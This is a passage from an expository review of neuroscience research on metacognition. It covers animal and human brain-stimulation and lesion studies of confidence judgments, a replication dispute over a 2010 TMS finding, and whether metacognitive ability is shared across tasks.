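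Pulses during the decision lowered the M-ratio in both monkeys. Under sham stimulation, the monkeys waited longer when they were right than when they were wrong, but this difference disappeared after real pulses. They also gave up on more correct answers. Pulses during the wait had no effect, so the click or twitch that a pulse can cause is unlikely to explain the results, since it would have been much the same at either time.

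Accuracy, response time and average waiting time, the measure of confidence, did not differ reliably between real and sham stimulation. Each monkey received both kinds of stimulation and completed about 2,300 trials, so the experiment meets most of the conditions for a clean comparison. Because a staircase controlled the difficulty, it again matters whether the pictures were equally hard in both conditions. They were clearly matched for one monkey (p = 0.80). The match was less certain for the other (p = 0.07), although its accuracy at each level of difficulty did not change.

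Normally, the monkeys' waiting time was unrelated to how fast they had answered. After pulses during the decision, they waited somewhat longer when they had answered quickly (a correlation of −0.20 between response time and waiting time). Cai and colleagues suspect that the monkeys had less direct information about their decisions and relied instead on their own speed as a clue. Fast answers were more often right, so speed was a usable clue, though a poor one. Relying on it may partly explain why the monkeys' metacognition got worse but did not vanish.

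### What a rat's patience reveals

Cai and colleagues took the waiting method from work on rats. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) gave rats a mixture of two odours, and the rats had to choose a port on the left or right depending on which odour was stronger. If a rat chose correctly, it received a drop of water after a random delay of half a second to eight seconds. If it chose wrongly, it received no water and no signal that it had made an error, so it had to decide when to leave and start again.

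Suppose a rat has already waited four seconds. Either it chose correctly and the delay is long, or it chose wrongly and no water will come. Each dry second makes the second possibility more likely, and a rat that was unsure to begin with should reach its limit sooner. For delays that follow an exponential distribution, Lak and colleagues derived the best time to leave:

t = τ × ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ) ]

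Here C is the rat's confidence, its estimate of the chance that it chose correctly. The time constant of the delays, τ, was 1.5 seconds, and k is the number of rewards per second that the rat can expect if it leaves and carries on with the session. For a rat that earns a reward every 15 seconds, kτ is 0.1. It should wait 3.9 seconds if it is 60% sure and 6.6 seconds if it is 90% sure.

The experimenters withheld the water on 10 to 15% of correct trials to measure how long a rat would wait after a correct choice, since the reward would have cut the wait short. The behavior of the ten rats fit the theory well. They waited longer after correct choices than after errors, and an easier mixture made them wait longer after correct choices but leave sooner after errors.

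This reversal rules out a simple rule such as "wait longer after a clear odour", which would also produce long waits after easy errors. It would be expected if the rats used the evidence behind their own choice. They get an easy mixture wrong only when noise pushes the evidence to the wrong side, and noise seldom pushes it far past the boundary, so the evidence for the wrong choice is usually weak and the rat has little confidence in it.

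Lak and colleagues then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex. The rats chose between the odours as accurately as before, but how long they waited no longer reflected their confidence. According to Adam Kepecs, who led the work, they still waited as long on average, and "would often wait a long time even when they were wrong" (Medical Xpress, 2014). The unchanged average matters because a rat that had become impatient or less thirsty would have left earlier overall.

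### Monkeys without an orbitofrontal cortex

If the rat result extends to monkeys, those with orbitofrontal damage should also be worse at judging their own accuracy. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) tested three monkeys with this damage, three with damage to the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and seven with no damage. The monkeys saw a red cross on a screen and later had to choose between its position and another one. One version of the task varied the delay before the choice from 1 to 16 seconds, and the other varied the distance between the two positions.

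The monkeys with orbitofrontal damage had normal M-ratios in both versions. Those with dorsolateral damage had lower M-ratios than the undamaged animals when distance varied, but not when delay varied. Their M-ratios were also normal in a third task, in which they had to work out a changing rule for matching shapes and colours. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the dorsolateral area supports a monkey's judgment of its spatial memory, and that the orbitofrontal cortex does not.

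This is the weakest of the animal studies. The monkeys never made a separate judgment about their answers. The researchers had recorded only response times, so they counted every answer faster than the animal's own median as confident and every slower one as unsure. Speed partly reflects confidence, but it also reflects attention and the difficulty of the trial. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* compared response time with waiting time in rats and found that waiting time reflected confidence much more faithfully.

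The M-ratio was noisy even in the undamaged monkeys. Kwok and colleagues shuffled each animal's fast and slow labels at random many times to see what M-ratio it would get with no metacognition. In the version with varying distance, three of the six undamaged monkeys that completed it had M-ratios that exceeded no more than 83% of the shuffled results. When the researchers defined fast and slow separately for each distance, to remove the effect of difficulty, the group difference remained for phi but was no longer significant for the M-ratio on their main tests.

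It is also unclear whether performance was intact in this study. In the version with varying distance, accuracy differed between the groups with a p-value of 0.061, which Kwok and colleagues treat as no impairment. With twelve animals, a difference that just misses significance is poor evidence of no impairment. The result agrees with the more convincing work on areas 9 and 46d but adds little to it.

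The normal scores after orbitofrontal damage seem to contradict the rat study. The difference between species may explain this, or the difference between judging an odour and remembering a place. Kwok and colleagues also point out that their task involved no wager. A rat at the water port has to estimate how likely it is to be right, then weigh this against the value of leaving. The orbitofrontal cortex is known to help estimate value. If silencing it disrupted only the second step, the rats would still have had accurate confidence but could not have used it to decide how long to stay. Their waiting times would have looked the same as if they had lost the confidence itself.

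## Can brain stimulation change metacognition alone?

Because researchers can't inject muscimol into healthy volunteers, they disturb a small region of the brain from outside the skull. Many use transcranial magnetic stimulation, the same magnetic pulses that Cai and colleagues applied to monkeys. The effect lasts only seconds or minutes, so researchers can compare each person with and without stimulation, as in the animal experiments.

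Pulses during a task can be distracting because, over the side of the forehead, they click, twitch the facial muscles and sometimes hurt. Theta-burst stimulation avoids this because it comes before the task. The coil delivers three pulses at a rate of 50 per second and repeats this burst every 200 milliseconds. The continuous version delivers 300 pulses over 20 seconds without a break. Over the motor cortex, it reduces excitability for about 20 minutes, and researchers generally assume that it does much the same elsewhere.

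The experiment also needs a comparison condition. In sham stimulation, the coil imitates the procedure without stimulating the brain, but people who have felt real pulses can often tell the difference. An active control delivers real pulses to a region that shouldn't affect the task, such as the vertex (the top of the head) or the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. This feels more like the real condition, but the comparison will be misleading if the control region does affect the task.

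### The 2010 experiment and the attempt to repeat it

In 2010, Rounis and colleagues gave 20 people theta-burst stimulation over the left and right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A square and a diamond appeared for 33 milliseconds, one on each side of the screen. Another image appeared a tenth of a second after the shapes did, making them hard to see. People said which shape was on which side and whether their view had been "clear" or "unclear" compared with other trials. A staircase procedure kept accuracy near 75% by adjusting the difficulty.

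After stimulation, people gave lower clarity ratings to shapes they had identified correctly. Meta-d′ minus d′, which some researchers use instead of the M-ratio, fell by about 0.35, or 0.4 relative to sham stimulation. This looked like direct evidence from healthy people that metacognitive sensitivity can fall while performance stays the same.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to repeat the experiment with the original team's software. They suspected that participants in 2010 had noticed the difference between real and sham stimulation and perhaps responded to what they thought the experimenters expected. They therefore stimulated the vertex as an active control. They also replaced the ratings "clear" and "unclear" with "random guess" and "at least some confidence", so that participants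 wouldn't have to keep a mental tally to use both about equally.

In their first experiment, they divided 90 people into five groups. One group received stimulation over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, as in 2010, and another over the vertex. The other three received it over the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, alone or together with the prefrontal cortex. Everyone did 300 trials before stimulation and 300 after.

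Bor and colleagues then excluded 37 people. Seven had problems with the stimulation and three were not accurate enough. The other 27 had a hit rate or false alarm rate below 0.05 or above 0.95, for either their answers or their confidence ratings. The last rule is there because the z conversion used to calculate d′ and meta-d′ becomes very steep near 0 and 1. Raising a hit rate from 0.50 to 0.54 increases z by 0.10, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 increases z by 0.68. A few trials can therefore produce a very high or low meta-d′ for someone who marks nearly every correct answer as confident.

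Only 24 of the remaining 53 people were in the two groups relevant to the replication, 12 in each. Meta-d′ minus d′ changed by 0.06 more in the prefrontal group than in the vertex group, a negligible difference (d = 0.09) in the opposite direction to the original finding. The parietal groups showed no effect either.

In the second experiment, Bor and colleagues first stimulated the prefrontal cortex of 27 people and kept 17 after exclusions. Anyone whose meta-d′ minus d′ changed by at least 0.4, in either direction, came back another day for stimulation of the vertex. Seven people qualified, but only three had got worse, while four had improved. Six of the seven also changed by more than 0.4 after vertex stimulation, so most of these large changes were probably noise.

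The average change after prefrontal stimulation was +0.07. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the 17 published scores, runs from about −0.22 to 0.35. This rules out an average fall as large as the one in 2010, at least for people who passed the exclusion rule, but it doesn't rule out a fall half that size.

### What happened when the excluded data went back in

Bor and colleagues reran the first experiment's analysis, this time including the people they had excluded for extreme rates. The prefrontal group did worse than the vertex group, with an effect size of 0.62 (p = 0.037, one-sided). However, more of the difference came from an unexplained rise of 0.45 in the vertex group than from a fall of 0.29 in the prefrontal group. Bor and colleagues regarded the effect as an artefact of unstable scores and suggested that the 2010 result might have the same cause. By their rule, 13 of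 the 20 participants in the 2010 study had produced at least one unstable block.

Brian Maniscalco, who had worked on the 2010 experiment and helped to invent meta-d′, disagreed. In *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2018), Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters tested the exclusion rule by simulation. They simulated participants whose d′ and criteria resembled those from 2010. To imitate the effect of stimulation, they added random noise to the evidence after the choice and before the rating. On average, this left d′ at about 1.7 and lowered meta-d′ from 1.56 to 1.17, which corresponds to a fall in M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.68.

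They then ran 1,000 simulated experiments with this effect and 1,000 without it, each with 17 people in the prefrontal group and 18 in the control group. When there was no effect, 4.6% of experiments produced a false positive with everyone included and 4.8% did after exclusions, so the exclusion rule did not reduce false positives. When there was an effect, 30% of experiments detected it with everyone included and 41% did after exclusions.

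Ruby and colleagues also asked what someone should believe after seeing an effect that disappears when the unstable data are removed. This happened in 8.9% of the simulated experiments with a real effect and 2.9% of those without one, so it was about three times as likely if the effect was real. Someone who had thought the effect as likely as not should now believe in it with a probability of

0.089 / (0.089 + 0.029) ≈ 0.75.

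They concluded that the failed replication actually supported the original finding.

But that 75% assumes that the restored result counts as significant. The simulated experiments used a two-sided test, which would double Bor and colleagues' one-sided p-value to 0.074 and score it as no effect. Ruby and colleagues' percentages imply that about 50% of experiments with a real effect, and 92% of those without one, would find no significant effect either before or after exclusions. If Bor and colleagues' experiment is counted among these, the probability of a real effect falls from 50% to about 35%. Whether a p-value is just above or just below 0.05 shouldn't change anyone's belief this much, so neither the 75% nor the 35% deserves much weight.

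*Response to Ruby et al* (Bor, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) also pointed out that the restored effect depended on one method of estimating meta-d′. Two other methods found no significant effect even with all participants included (p = 0.66 and 0.65). Bor and colleagues argued that the false positive rate was irrelevant, because a score that no longer measures metacognition should be excluded regardless of its effect on the statistics. They also objected that the simulations took their settings from the 2010 data rather than the replication.

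Ruby and colleagues suggested a better way to deal with unstable scores, which was to give people more than two confidence levels. Two levels yield only one point on the type 2 ROC curve, so one extreme rate can ruin the estimate. Bor and colleagues agreed, but had kept two levels because the original experiment used two. Ruby and colleagues also reluctantly applied the exclusion rule to the 2010 data. Only seven people remained and the effect disappeared, but even a real effect probably would in such a small group.

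The 2010 finding remains unconfirmed after this exchange, and neither team had much chance of detecting the effect if it exists. In the simulations, the original experiment had a power of only 31%, so the true effect, if there is one, is probably smaller than the one published in 2010. Bor and colleagues called for a higher-powered experiment to settle the question, while Ruby and colleagues thought the existing evidence already made the effect likely.

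### Trying again with brain scans to guide the coil

Rounis and Bor both placed the coil five centimetres forward of the spot where stimulation makes the hand twitch. Because brains differ, this point can lie over different parts of the prefrontal cortex in different people. Later teams used a scan of each participant's brain to position the coil.

Lapate, Samaha and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported*, applied theta-burst stimulation to the left lateral prefrontal cortex, close to where they estimated the 2010 pulses had landed on that side. They used the somatosensory cortex as the control site. Participants saw faces for 17 milliseconds at six levels of contrast, said whether each was upright or upside down, and rated on a four-point scale how clearly they had seen it.

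At the contrast nearest each person's threshold, prefrontal stimulation reduced metacognitive sensitivity in the 28 people analysed, as measured by the area under the type 2 ROC (effect size 0.44, p = 0.027) and meta-d′ (effect size 0.40, p = 0.046). Average clarity ratings and d′ did not change reliably. The evidence was weaker for a drop in meta-d′ minus d′ (effect size 0.33, p = 0.094), the only one of the three measures that corrects for performance. An analysis of all six contrasts did find a reliable contrast-dependent effect on this measure, with the losses at intermediate contrasts.

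These results lend some support to the 2010 finding, but the ratings changed differently. In 2010, people reported seeing shapes less clearly when they had identified them correctly, whereas Lapate and colleagues' participants reported seeing faces more clearly when they had got them wrong. Either change makes ratings less informative, but if stimulation had the same effect in both experiments, one would expect the ratings to change in the same way.

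The participants also judged whether faces looked happy or fearful, and stimulation had no effect on metacognition in that task. Lapate and colleagues are cautious about this contrast because the difference between the tasks was reliable on only one measure.

In *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness*, Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023) again used the square and the diamond. They preregistered the study and stimulated each person on three days, over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex or the somatosensory cortex. They analysed 21 of the 33 people who finished. With the original shapes, stimulation changed neither the clarity ratings nor metacognitive efficiency.

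Martin and colleagues also tested illusory versions of the shapes, in which discs with a wedge cut out suggest the corners of a square or diamond that isn't there. For these, prefrontal stimulation did lower efficiency, but parietal stimulation did not. They suggest that the prefrontal cortex supplies expectations, which people need more when the image is incomplete. This is plausible, but the finding needs repeating because it is a single positive result from a study of two regions, two tasks and two outcomes, and the pandemic kept the researchers from reaching their planned sample.

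### Disrupting a region can improve metacognition

Several experiments have found that using stimulation to interfere with the anterior prefrontal cortex improves confidence judgments. If this region produces those judgments, interference should make them worse, as damage to it seemed to do in Fleming and colleagues' seven patients. In 2016, Rahnev and colleagues applied a 40-second theta-burst protocol to the right side of the brain. Confidence was more informative after stimulation of either the anterior prefrontal cortex or a forward part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex than after stimulation of a control site.

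Hobot, Skóra and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Theta Burst Stimulation to the left anterior medial prefrontal cortex*, found a similar improvement after stimulating the inner surface of the left frontal lobe. Compared with sham stimulation, continuous stimulation raised metacognitive efficiency without significantly changing how well people identified the images. People gave lower visibility ratings when they were wrong, which made their ratings a better guide to their accuracy. Intermittent stimulation, which delivers the bursts with pauses between them, had no such effect.

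In *Distinguishing the Role of Dorsolateral and Anterior PFC in Visual Metacognition*, Shekhar (2021) stimulated people's brains while they were forming their confidence. Participants judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 with the same key press. On every trial, the coil delivered three pulses, at 250, 350 and 450 milliseconds after the patch appeared. In different blocks of 40 trials, the coil was over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the right anterior prefrontal cortex or the somatosensory cortex.

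In the 18 people analysed, dorsolateral stimulation lowered average confidence by 0.09 points on the four-point scale compared with the somatosensory control (p = 0.005). The change was small but consistent, and the t-value implies an effect size of about 0.75. Stimulation did not reliably change the M-ratio, and accuracy, response time and d′ stayed much the same.

Anterior stimulation did not change average confidence and had no overall effect on the M-ratio (p = 0.74). Shekhar then split each block in half, in case the effect took time to build up. From the first half to the second, the M-ratio rose by 0.22 with anterior stimulation and fell by 0.06 with somatosensory stimulation. The difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.028), but Shekhar looked for it after the main test found no effect, and each M-ratio was calculated from about 120 trials per person. This result is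 much weaker evidence than the fall in confidence.

Shekhar explained the two results with a model in which the dorsolateral cortex reads out the strength of the evidence and the anterior cortex turns it into a confidence rating. As in ordinary signal detection theory, the evidence is a number, r, whose sign determines the answer. The confidence process receives a read-out of r, adds its own random noise with standard deviation σ, and compares the result with the confidence criteria.

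In this model, dorsolateral stimulation subtracts 0.072 from the size of r before it reaches the confidence stage. All the evidence then looks slightly weaker, so people become less confident in both right and wrong answers, and their confidence remains about as informative as before. Anterior stimulation instead reduces the noise, σ, so confidence follows the evidence more closely and the M-ratio rises, although the answers don't change.

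Interfering with a region can make its output less noisy because the "noise" in the model includes everything other than the evidence from the current trial, such as a person's earlier ratings or their sense of how well they are paying attention. Many of these influences are useless in a laboratory task with one fixed difficulty, so losing them could help, though some of them might be informative in ordinary life.

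The simulations reproduced both findings, but Shekhar chose the settings to match the data, so this shows only that the account could explain them. Matching the anterior cortex finding also required an extreme drop in noise, from 0.75 to 0.10 in the second half of the blocks, which would mean that a few magnetic pulses removed nearly all of it.

### Two experiments with weak electric currents

Electrodes on the scalp can also pass a weak current through the brain. Direct current flows steadily in one direction and makes neurons under the positive electrode somewhat more likely to fire. Alternating current reverses direction at a chosen frequency, and researchers hope that the brain's rhythms will synchronize with it. Both methods are gentler than magnetic pulses, but their effects are harder to confine to one region.

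In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, Mattes and Soutschek (2025) applied direct current over the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the inner surface of the frontal lobe. They predicted that stimulation would make people less confident, because scanning studies had linked greater activity in this region to lower confidence. The 35 participants did the dot task that Fleming and colleagues had given to patients, alternating between real and sham stimulation.

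Confidence fell as predicted (p = 0.004, effect size about 0.5), while accuracy and response time did not change reliably. The M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency, was 0.44 under sham and 0.53 under stimulation, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.20). Metacognitive efficiency may still have changed, because with 96 trials per condition, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.05 to a rise of 0.23, which is about half the sham value. Stimulation had no effect on a test of understanding other people's beliefs, which is relevant to the theory that metacognition is mindreading applied to oneself.

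In *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition*, Kapetaniou, Moisa and colleagues (2025) applied alternating current over the anterior prefrontal cortex while people chose between money now and more money later. A choice might be between 7 Swiss francs today and 10 in 20 days. Participants then rated from 0 to 7 how confident they were that they had made the best choice.

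Such choices have no correct answer, so the researchers couldn't calculate an M-ratio. They first estimated from each person's choices how quickly money lost value for them with delay, using the formula

value today = amount / (1 + k × delay in days).

Someone with a k of 0.02 values 10 francs in 20 days at about 7.1 francs today. If the alternative is 7 francs now, the two options are worth nearly the same to them, so low confidence makes sense. If it is 3 francs now, the choice should be easy. The measure of metacognitive accuracy was how much more closely people's choices followed the difference in value when they were confident than when they were unsure.

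The same laboratory had previously found that alternating current at a theta rhythm, five cycles per second, improved this kind of accuracy. Kapetaniou and colleagues expected another improvement, but among the 39 people analysed, theta stimulation lowered the measure by about a quarter compared with sham (p = 0.04). Stimulation at ten cycles per second, the control rhythm, produced a smaller drop that was not statistically reliable (p = 0.19). The effects of the two rhythms did not differ reliably (p = 0.42), so the result doesn't show that the theta rhythm in particular was responsible.

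Kapetaniou and colleagues noticed that they had used about twice the current of the earlier study, up to 4 milliamps instead of 2. They tested another 30 people at 2 milliamps and kept 27. These results suggested an improvement, and they propose that a moderate current helps while a strong one harms. This explanation fits all three data sets, but they came up with it after the prediction failed. A useful test would compare both currents in the same people and state the expected direction of each effect in advance.

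It's also less clear here than in the other experiments that the first-order task was unaffected. Estimated discount rates and the consistency of choices did not differ reliably between conditions, but choices followed the value difference somewhat less closely under theta stimulation (p = 0.08). Since the measure of metacognition uses the same values, a change in how people chose could have contributed to the apparent change in how well they judged their choices.

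Brain scans showed that theta stimulation also reduced the coupling between the anterior and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex during uncertain judgments. Kapetaniou and colleagues take this as evidence that the anterior region gets information about the decision from the dorsolateral one, much as in Shekhar's model. But without stimulation, people with stronger coupling had poorer metacognition (r = −0.47). The researchers suggest that these people had to work harder to judge their choices. That could be true, but it means that weaker coupling goes with better metacognition across people and with worse metacognition across conditions.

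### Confidence outside the prefrontal cortex

Stimulating regions with no obvious role in self-monitoring can also change confidence. *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* reports experiments that applied single pulses over the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. When people were correct, a pulse on the side of the brain that mainly controls the responding hand made them more confident, while a pulse on the other side made them less confident. The pulses did not change their accuracy.

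The effect appeared whether the pulse came before the visual judgment or just after it. This suggests that people base their confidence on how their response was prepared as well as on what they saw. *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* also reports some sign of the opposite effect when people were wrong, so the pulses may have changed both the level of confidence and how informative it was.

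*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* discusses an experiment in which low-intensity pulses to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, lowered task performance (d′) but raised confidence. The researchers reproduced this in an artificial neural network by adding random noise to its first layer. Noise in the next-to-last layer lowered meta-d′ more than d′, as Rounis and colleagues had reported for prefrontal stimulation.

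### Comparing the results by region

The table compares the prefrontal experiments. Effect sizes are in standard deviations. Those for Shekhar and for Mattes and Soutschek come from the published t-values.

| Region | Study | Average confidence or clarity | Sensitivity or efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral, both sides | Rounis and colleagues | Fell after real and sham alike | Fell (0.69) |
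| Dorsolateral, both sides | Bor and colleagues | No reliable change | No reliable change (0.09) |
| Dorsolateral, both sides | Martin and colleagues | No reliable change with original shapes | Fell with illusory shapes only |
| Lateral, left | Lapate and colleagues | No reliable change | Sensitivity fell (0.40 to 0.44), efficiency uncertain (0.33) |
| Dorsolateral, right | Shekhar | Fell (0.75) | No reliable change |
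| Anterior, right | Shekhar | No reliable change | Rose in later trials only |
| Anterior medial, left | Hobot and colleagues | Fell on errors | Rose |
| Anterior, alternating current | Kapetaniou and colleagues | No reliable change | Fell at 4 mA, seemed to rise at 2 mA |
| Dorsomedial, direct current | Mattes and Soutschek | Fell (0.5) | No reliable change |

Lapate and colleagues think that the conflicting results for the lateral prefrontal cortex partly reflect where the coil was placed. Their site and the estimated 2010 site on the left lie further back and further to the side than the sites on the right that Shekhar and Rahnev stimulated, and have stronger links with the visual cortex. Different patches of a large region could easily do different things. But the studies also differ in side, protocol, task and measure, so almost any pattern of results could easily be given an anatomical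 explanation. None of these experiments compared both patches in the same people to see whether stimulating one made metacognition worse and stimulating the other made it better.

The evidence that performance stayed intact also varies in quality. Rounis, Bor and Martin used staircases, which adjust contrast to hold accuracy steady, so an effect on perception should appear as a change in the contrast people needed. Bor and Martin found no reliable change. Lapate and Shekhar tested people at fixed contrasts, where accuracy could fall, and found no reliable drop. Their results are better evidence that prefrontal stimulation doesn't affect task performance.

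These experiments separate metacognitive bias from accuracy most clearly. Shekhar predicted a change in average confidence and found one without a reliable change in accuracy, as did Mattes and Soutschek. The results for metacognitive sensitivity are less consistent, but average confidence is much easier to measure reliably than the M-ratio. The same experiment could therefore detect a small change in bias and miss a larger one in sensitivity, so the inconsistent results don't show that sensitivity is more tightly linked to accuracy than bias is.

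Lapate and colleagues planned their study around the 2010 effect of 0.69, which 19 people would have been enough to detect. If the true effect on efficiency is nearer to the 0.33 they found, an experiment the size of theirs (28 people) would detect it about 40% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 75 people, each tested under both real and control stimulation. No experiment in the table analysed more than about half that many people in both conditions.

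## Is metacognition one ability or several?

The seven patients with anterior prefrontal damage judged their own answers poorly when they compared dots but normally when they recognised words. That would be odd if people had a single ability to judge their own answers. To find out whether healthy people have one, psychologists give the same people several tasks and check whether those who are good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones in perceptual tasks are also good at it in tests of memory or knowledge.

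Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues, in *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory* (2023), distinguish four possibilities. Under strong generality, one monitor serves every task. Under domain specificity, each domain has its own monitor and the monitors share nothing. Under weak generality, the monitors are separate but use some of the same methods, such as treating a slow answer as doubtful. Spurious generality can mislead researchers, because mood or attention can affect the tasks themselves and make people's scores rise and fall together even if the monitors have nothing in common.

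### Perception and memory

People who judge their own accuracy well on one perceptual task tend to do so on others. Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, tested people's perception of contrast and orientation. Metacognitive ability on one task predicted metacognitive ability on the other, although performance on one did not predict performance on the other.

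In 2018, Rouault and colleagues pooled 19 experiments. The average correlation in metacognitive ability was 0.55 between two perceptual tasks, but only 0.09 between perception and memory (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.21), so there may have been no link between the latter two.

Part of the 0.55 correlation could be spurious. Rahnev and Fleming showed that measures of metacognition are inflated for people whose staircases vary more in difficulty. Someone whose attention drifts in one visual task, making the staircase vary, will probably drift in another, which could inflate their scores on both. Memory tasks seldom use staircases, so they would not share this inflation.

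The 0.09 is no more certain, because most studies that compared memory with perception were small, usually with 23 to 52 people. *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source* reports a correlation of −0.17 between a visual and a memory task, from 24 people. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of that size would detect it about three times in ten. In the same project, efficiency in judging one's own movements did correlate with efficiency in vision (0.46, from 30 people).

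The format of the tasks also matters. Some studies compared a perceptual task that offered two alternatives with a yes-or-no memory task, in which people judged whether a single word was old or new. Confidence is usually less informative after a "no" than after a "yes", perhaps because there is little evidence to inspect when something seems to be absent. A mismatch in format could therefore hide a real link between metacognition in the two domains. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, tested 100 people and found that metacognitive efficiency in vision and in short-term memory correlated at 0.31 when both tasks offered two alternatives, but found no such link when the tasks required a yes or no.

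### Four tasks and 181 students

In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid these problems. The title refers to g, the general factor that intelligence researchers use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The researchers gave 181 students four two-choice tasks of 40 trials each.

In one task, the students studied pairs of words and later picked each word's partner. Another was a general-knowledge quiz, and a third was the familiar choice between two circles of dots. The last tested attention and working memory. A string such as 7A5N2 appeared for one second, and the students had to add up the numbers and remember the letters, so the correct answer was 14AN. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100% after every answer.

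The table shows how strongly people's scores correlated between each pair of tasks. The last two columns give two estimates of the correlation in metacognitive efficiency.

| Pair of tasks | Performance (d′) | Average confidence | M-ratio, each person scored separately | M-ratio, hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Word pairs and quiz | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
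| Word pairs and letter strings | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Dots and quiz | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Dots and letter strings | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Quiz and letter strings | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

In the hierarchical model, five of the six correlations in efficiency were reliably above zero. The exception was between word pairs and dots, the comparison between memory and perception that earlier studies had made. The highest correlation was between dots and quiz, even though students who did well on one of these tasks were no more likely to do well on the other. Skill at the tasks therefore doesn't explain that correlation.

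Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that useful confidence ratings reflected skill at recognising how hard a question is. In the dot task, one circle always held 50 dots and the other held anything from 25 to 75, so some displays were obvious and others nearly impossible to judge. Quiz questions also vary in difficulty, and people largely agree on which are obscure. It is harder to tell which word pairs will be difficult to remember. On this account, a student could give useful ratings by marking obscure questions "unsure", without noticing anything about their own answer, just as anyone could if half the stimuli were obvious and half were invisible.

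The data also have weaknesses. *Multidomain Metacognitive Task Assessment* describes a reanalysis that found ceiling effects (many scores close to the maximum), accuracy inflated by lucky guesses between two options, and missing confidence ratings. The guessing is the least serious of these, because d′ already allows for it. The ceiling effects are more serious. The average d′ for letter strings was 2.58, which corresponds to about 90% correct, or four errors in 40 trials. That is far too few errors to measure how well one person separates right answers from wrong ones. The pilot study that reported these problems includes redesigned tasks, but they have been tested only on small samples so far.

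Mazancieux and colleagues preregistered a simpler analysis that used the area under the type 2 ROC. They switched to the hierarchical model after collecting the data. They had a good reason, since the area depends on accuracy, which differed widely between the tasks. But the choice of method greatly affected the results.

### Why the two methods disagree

When Mazancieux and colleagues scored each student separately, the six correlations averaged 0.15 and only two were reliable. The hierarchical model, applied to almost the same data, gave an average of 0.48.

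Random error in people's scores weakens correlations. If the true correlation between two abilities is r, and the tests of them have reliabilities a and b, the expected correlation between the scores is

r × √(a × b).

A hierarchical model is designed to estimate r directly. It assumes that people's true M-ratios (strictly, their logarithms) follow a bell curve in each task and that people's positions on these curves may correlate between tasks. It estimates the curves, the correlations and everyone's M-ratio together from the raw counts of answers and ratings. A student who made only two or three errors has an uncertain M-ratio and so has little influence on the result.

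By the formula above, the two averages agree if the separate scores had a reliability of about 0.32. That is plausible for 40 trials, since Rahnev found an average reliability of 0.42 across his measures with 50 trials. Mazancieux and colleagues also simulated data with known correlations. With 40 trials per task, the hierarchical model estimated those correlations more accurately than separate scoring did, and with 400 trials the two methods performed about equally well.

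The same reasoning makes the older null results less convincing. If the measures that Rouault and colleagues pooled had a reliability of about 0.4, their upper limit of 0.21 for the correlation between metacognitive ability in perception and in memory would be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5.

However, Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues warn that hierarchical models can also inflate correlations. Metacognitive bias is a further problem. People who are confident in one task tend to be confident in others, and the M-ratio depends slightly on confidence. A general tendency to be confident could therefore be mistaken for a general ability to judge one's own performance.

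A rough calculation suggests that bias explains only part of the correlation between M-ratios in different tasks. Suppose average confidence correlates at 0.3 with the M-ratio in each task, and at 0.31 between tasks, which is the average in the table. Bias alone would then produce a correlation of 0.3 × 0.31 × 0.3, or about 0.03, between the separately scored M-ratios, about a fifth of the 0.15 that Mazancieux and colleagues found. Lapses of attention and differences in motivation could also add to the correlation, and a model that corrects for random error would scale up these spurious contributions along with any genuine one.

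### Later studies with more tasks

In *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered study of metacognition in visual perception, memory and two kinds of general knowledge, nutrition and global economics. Their quiz adapted its difficulty to each person. Metacognitive efficiency correlated across domains even after they controlled for cognitive ability, with up to 15 to 20% of the variance shared (a correlation of about 0.39 to 0.45).

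The link was weakest between the two quizzes, although they looked alike and people did equally well on both. Lund and colleagues suspect this is because people hold different beliefs about how much they know about each subject. Someone who thinks they are hopeless at economics may doubt even their good answers. But such a belief would mainly lower their average confidence. It would make their confidence less informative about which answers were right only if they relied on it instead of the evidence about individual questions.

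In *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*, Mazancieux, Hat and colleagues (2026) analysed ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with 253 to 547 participants. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed set of underlying abilities explains a table of correlations. The results favoured weak generality, with one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive tasks.

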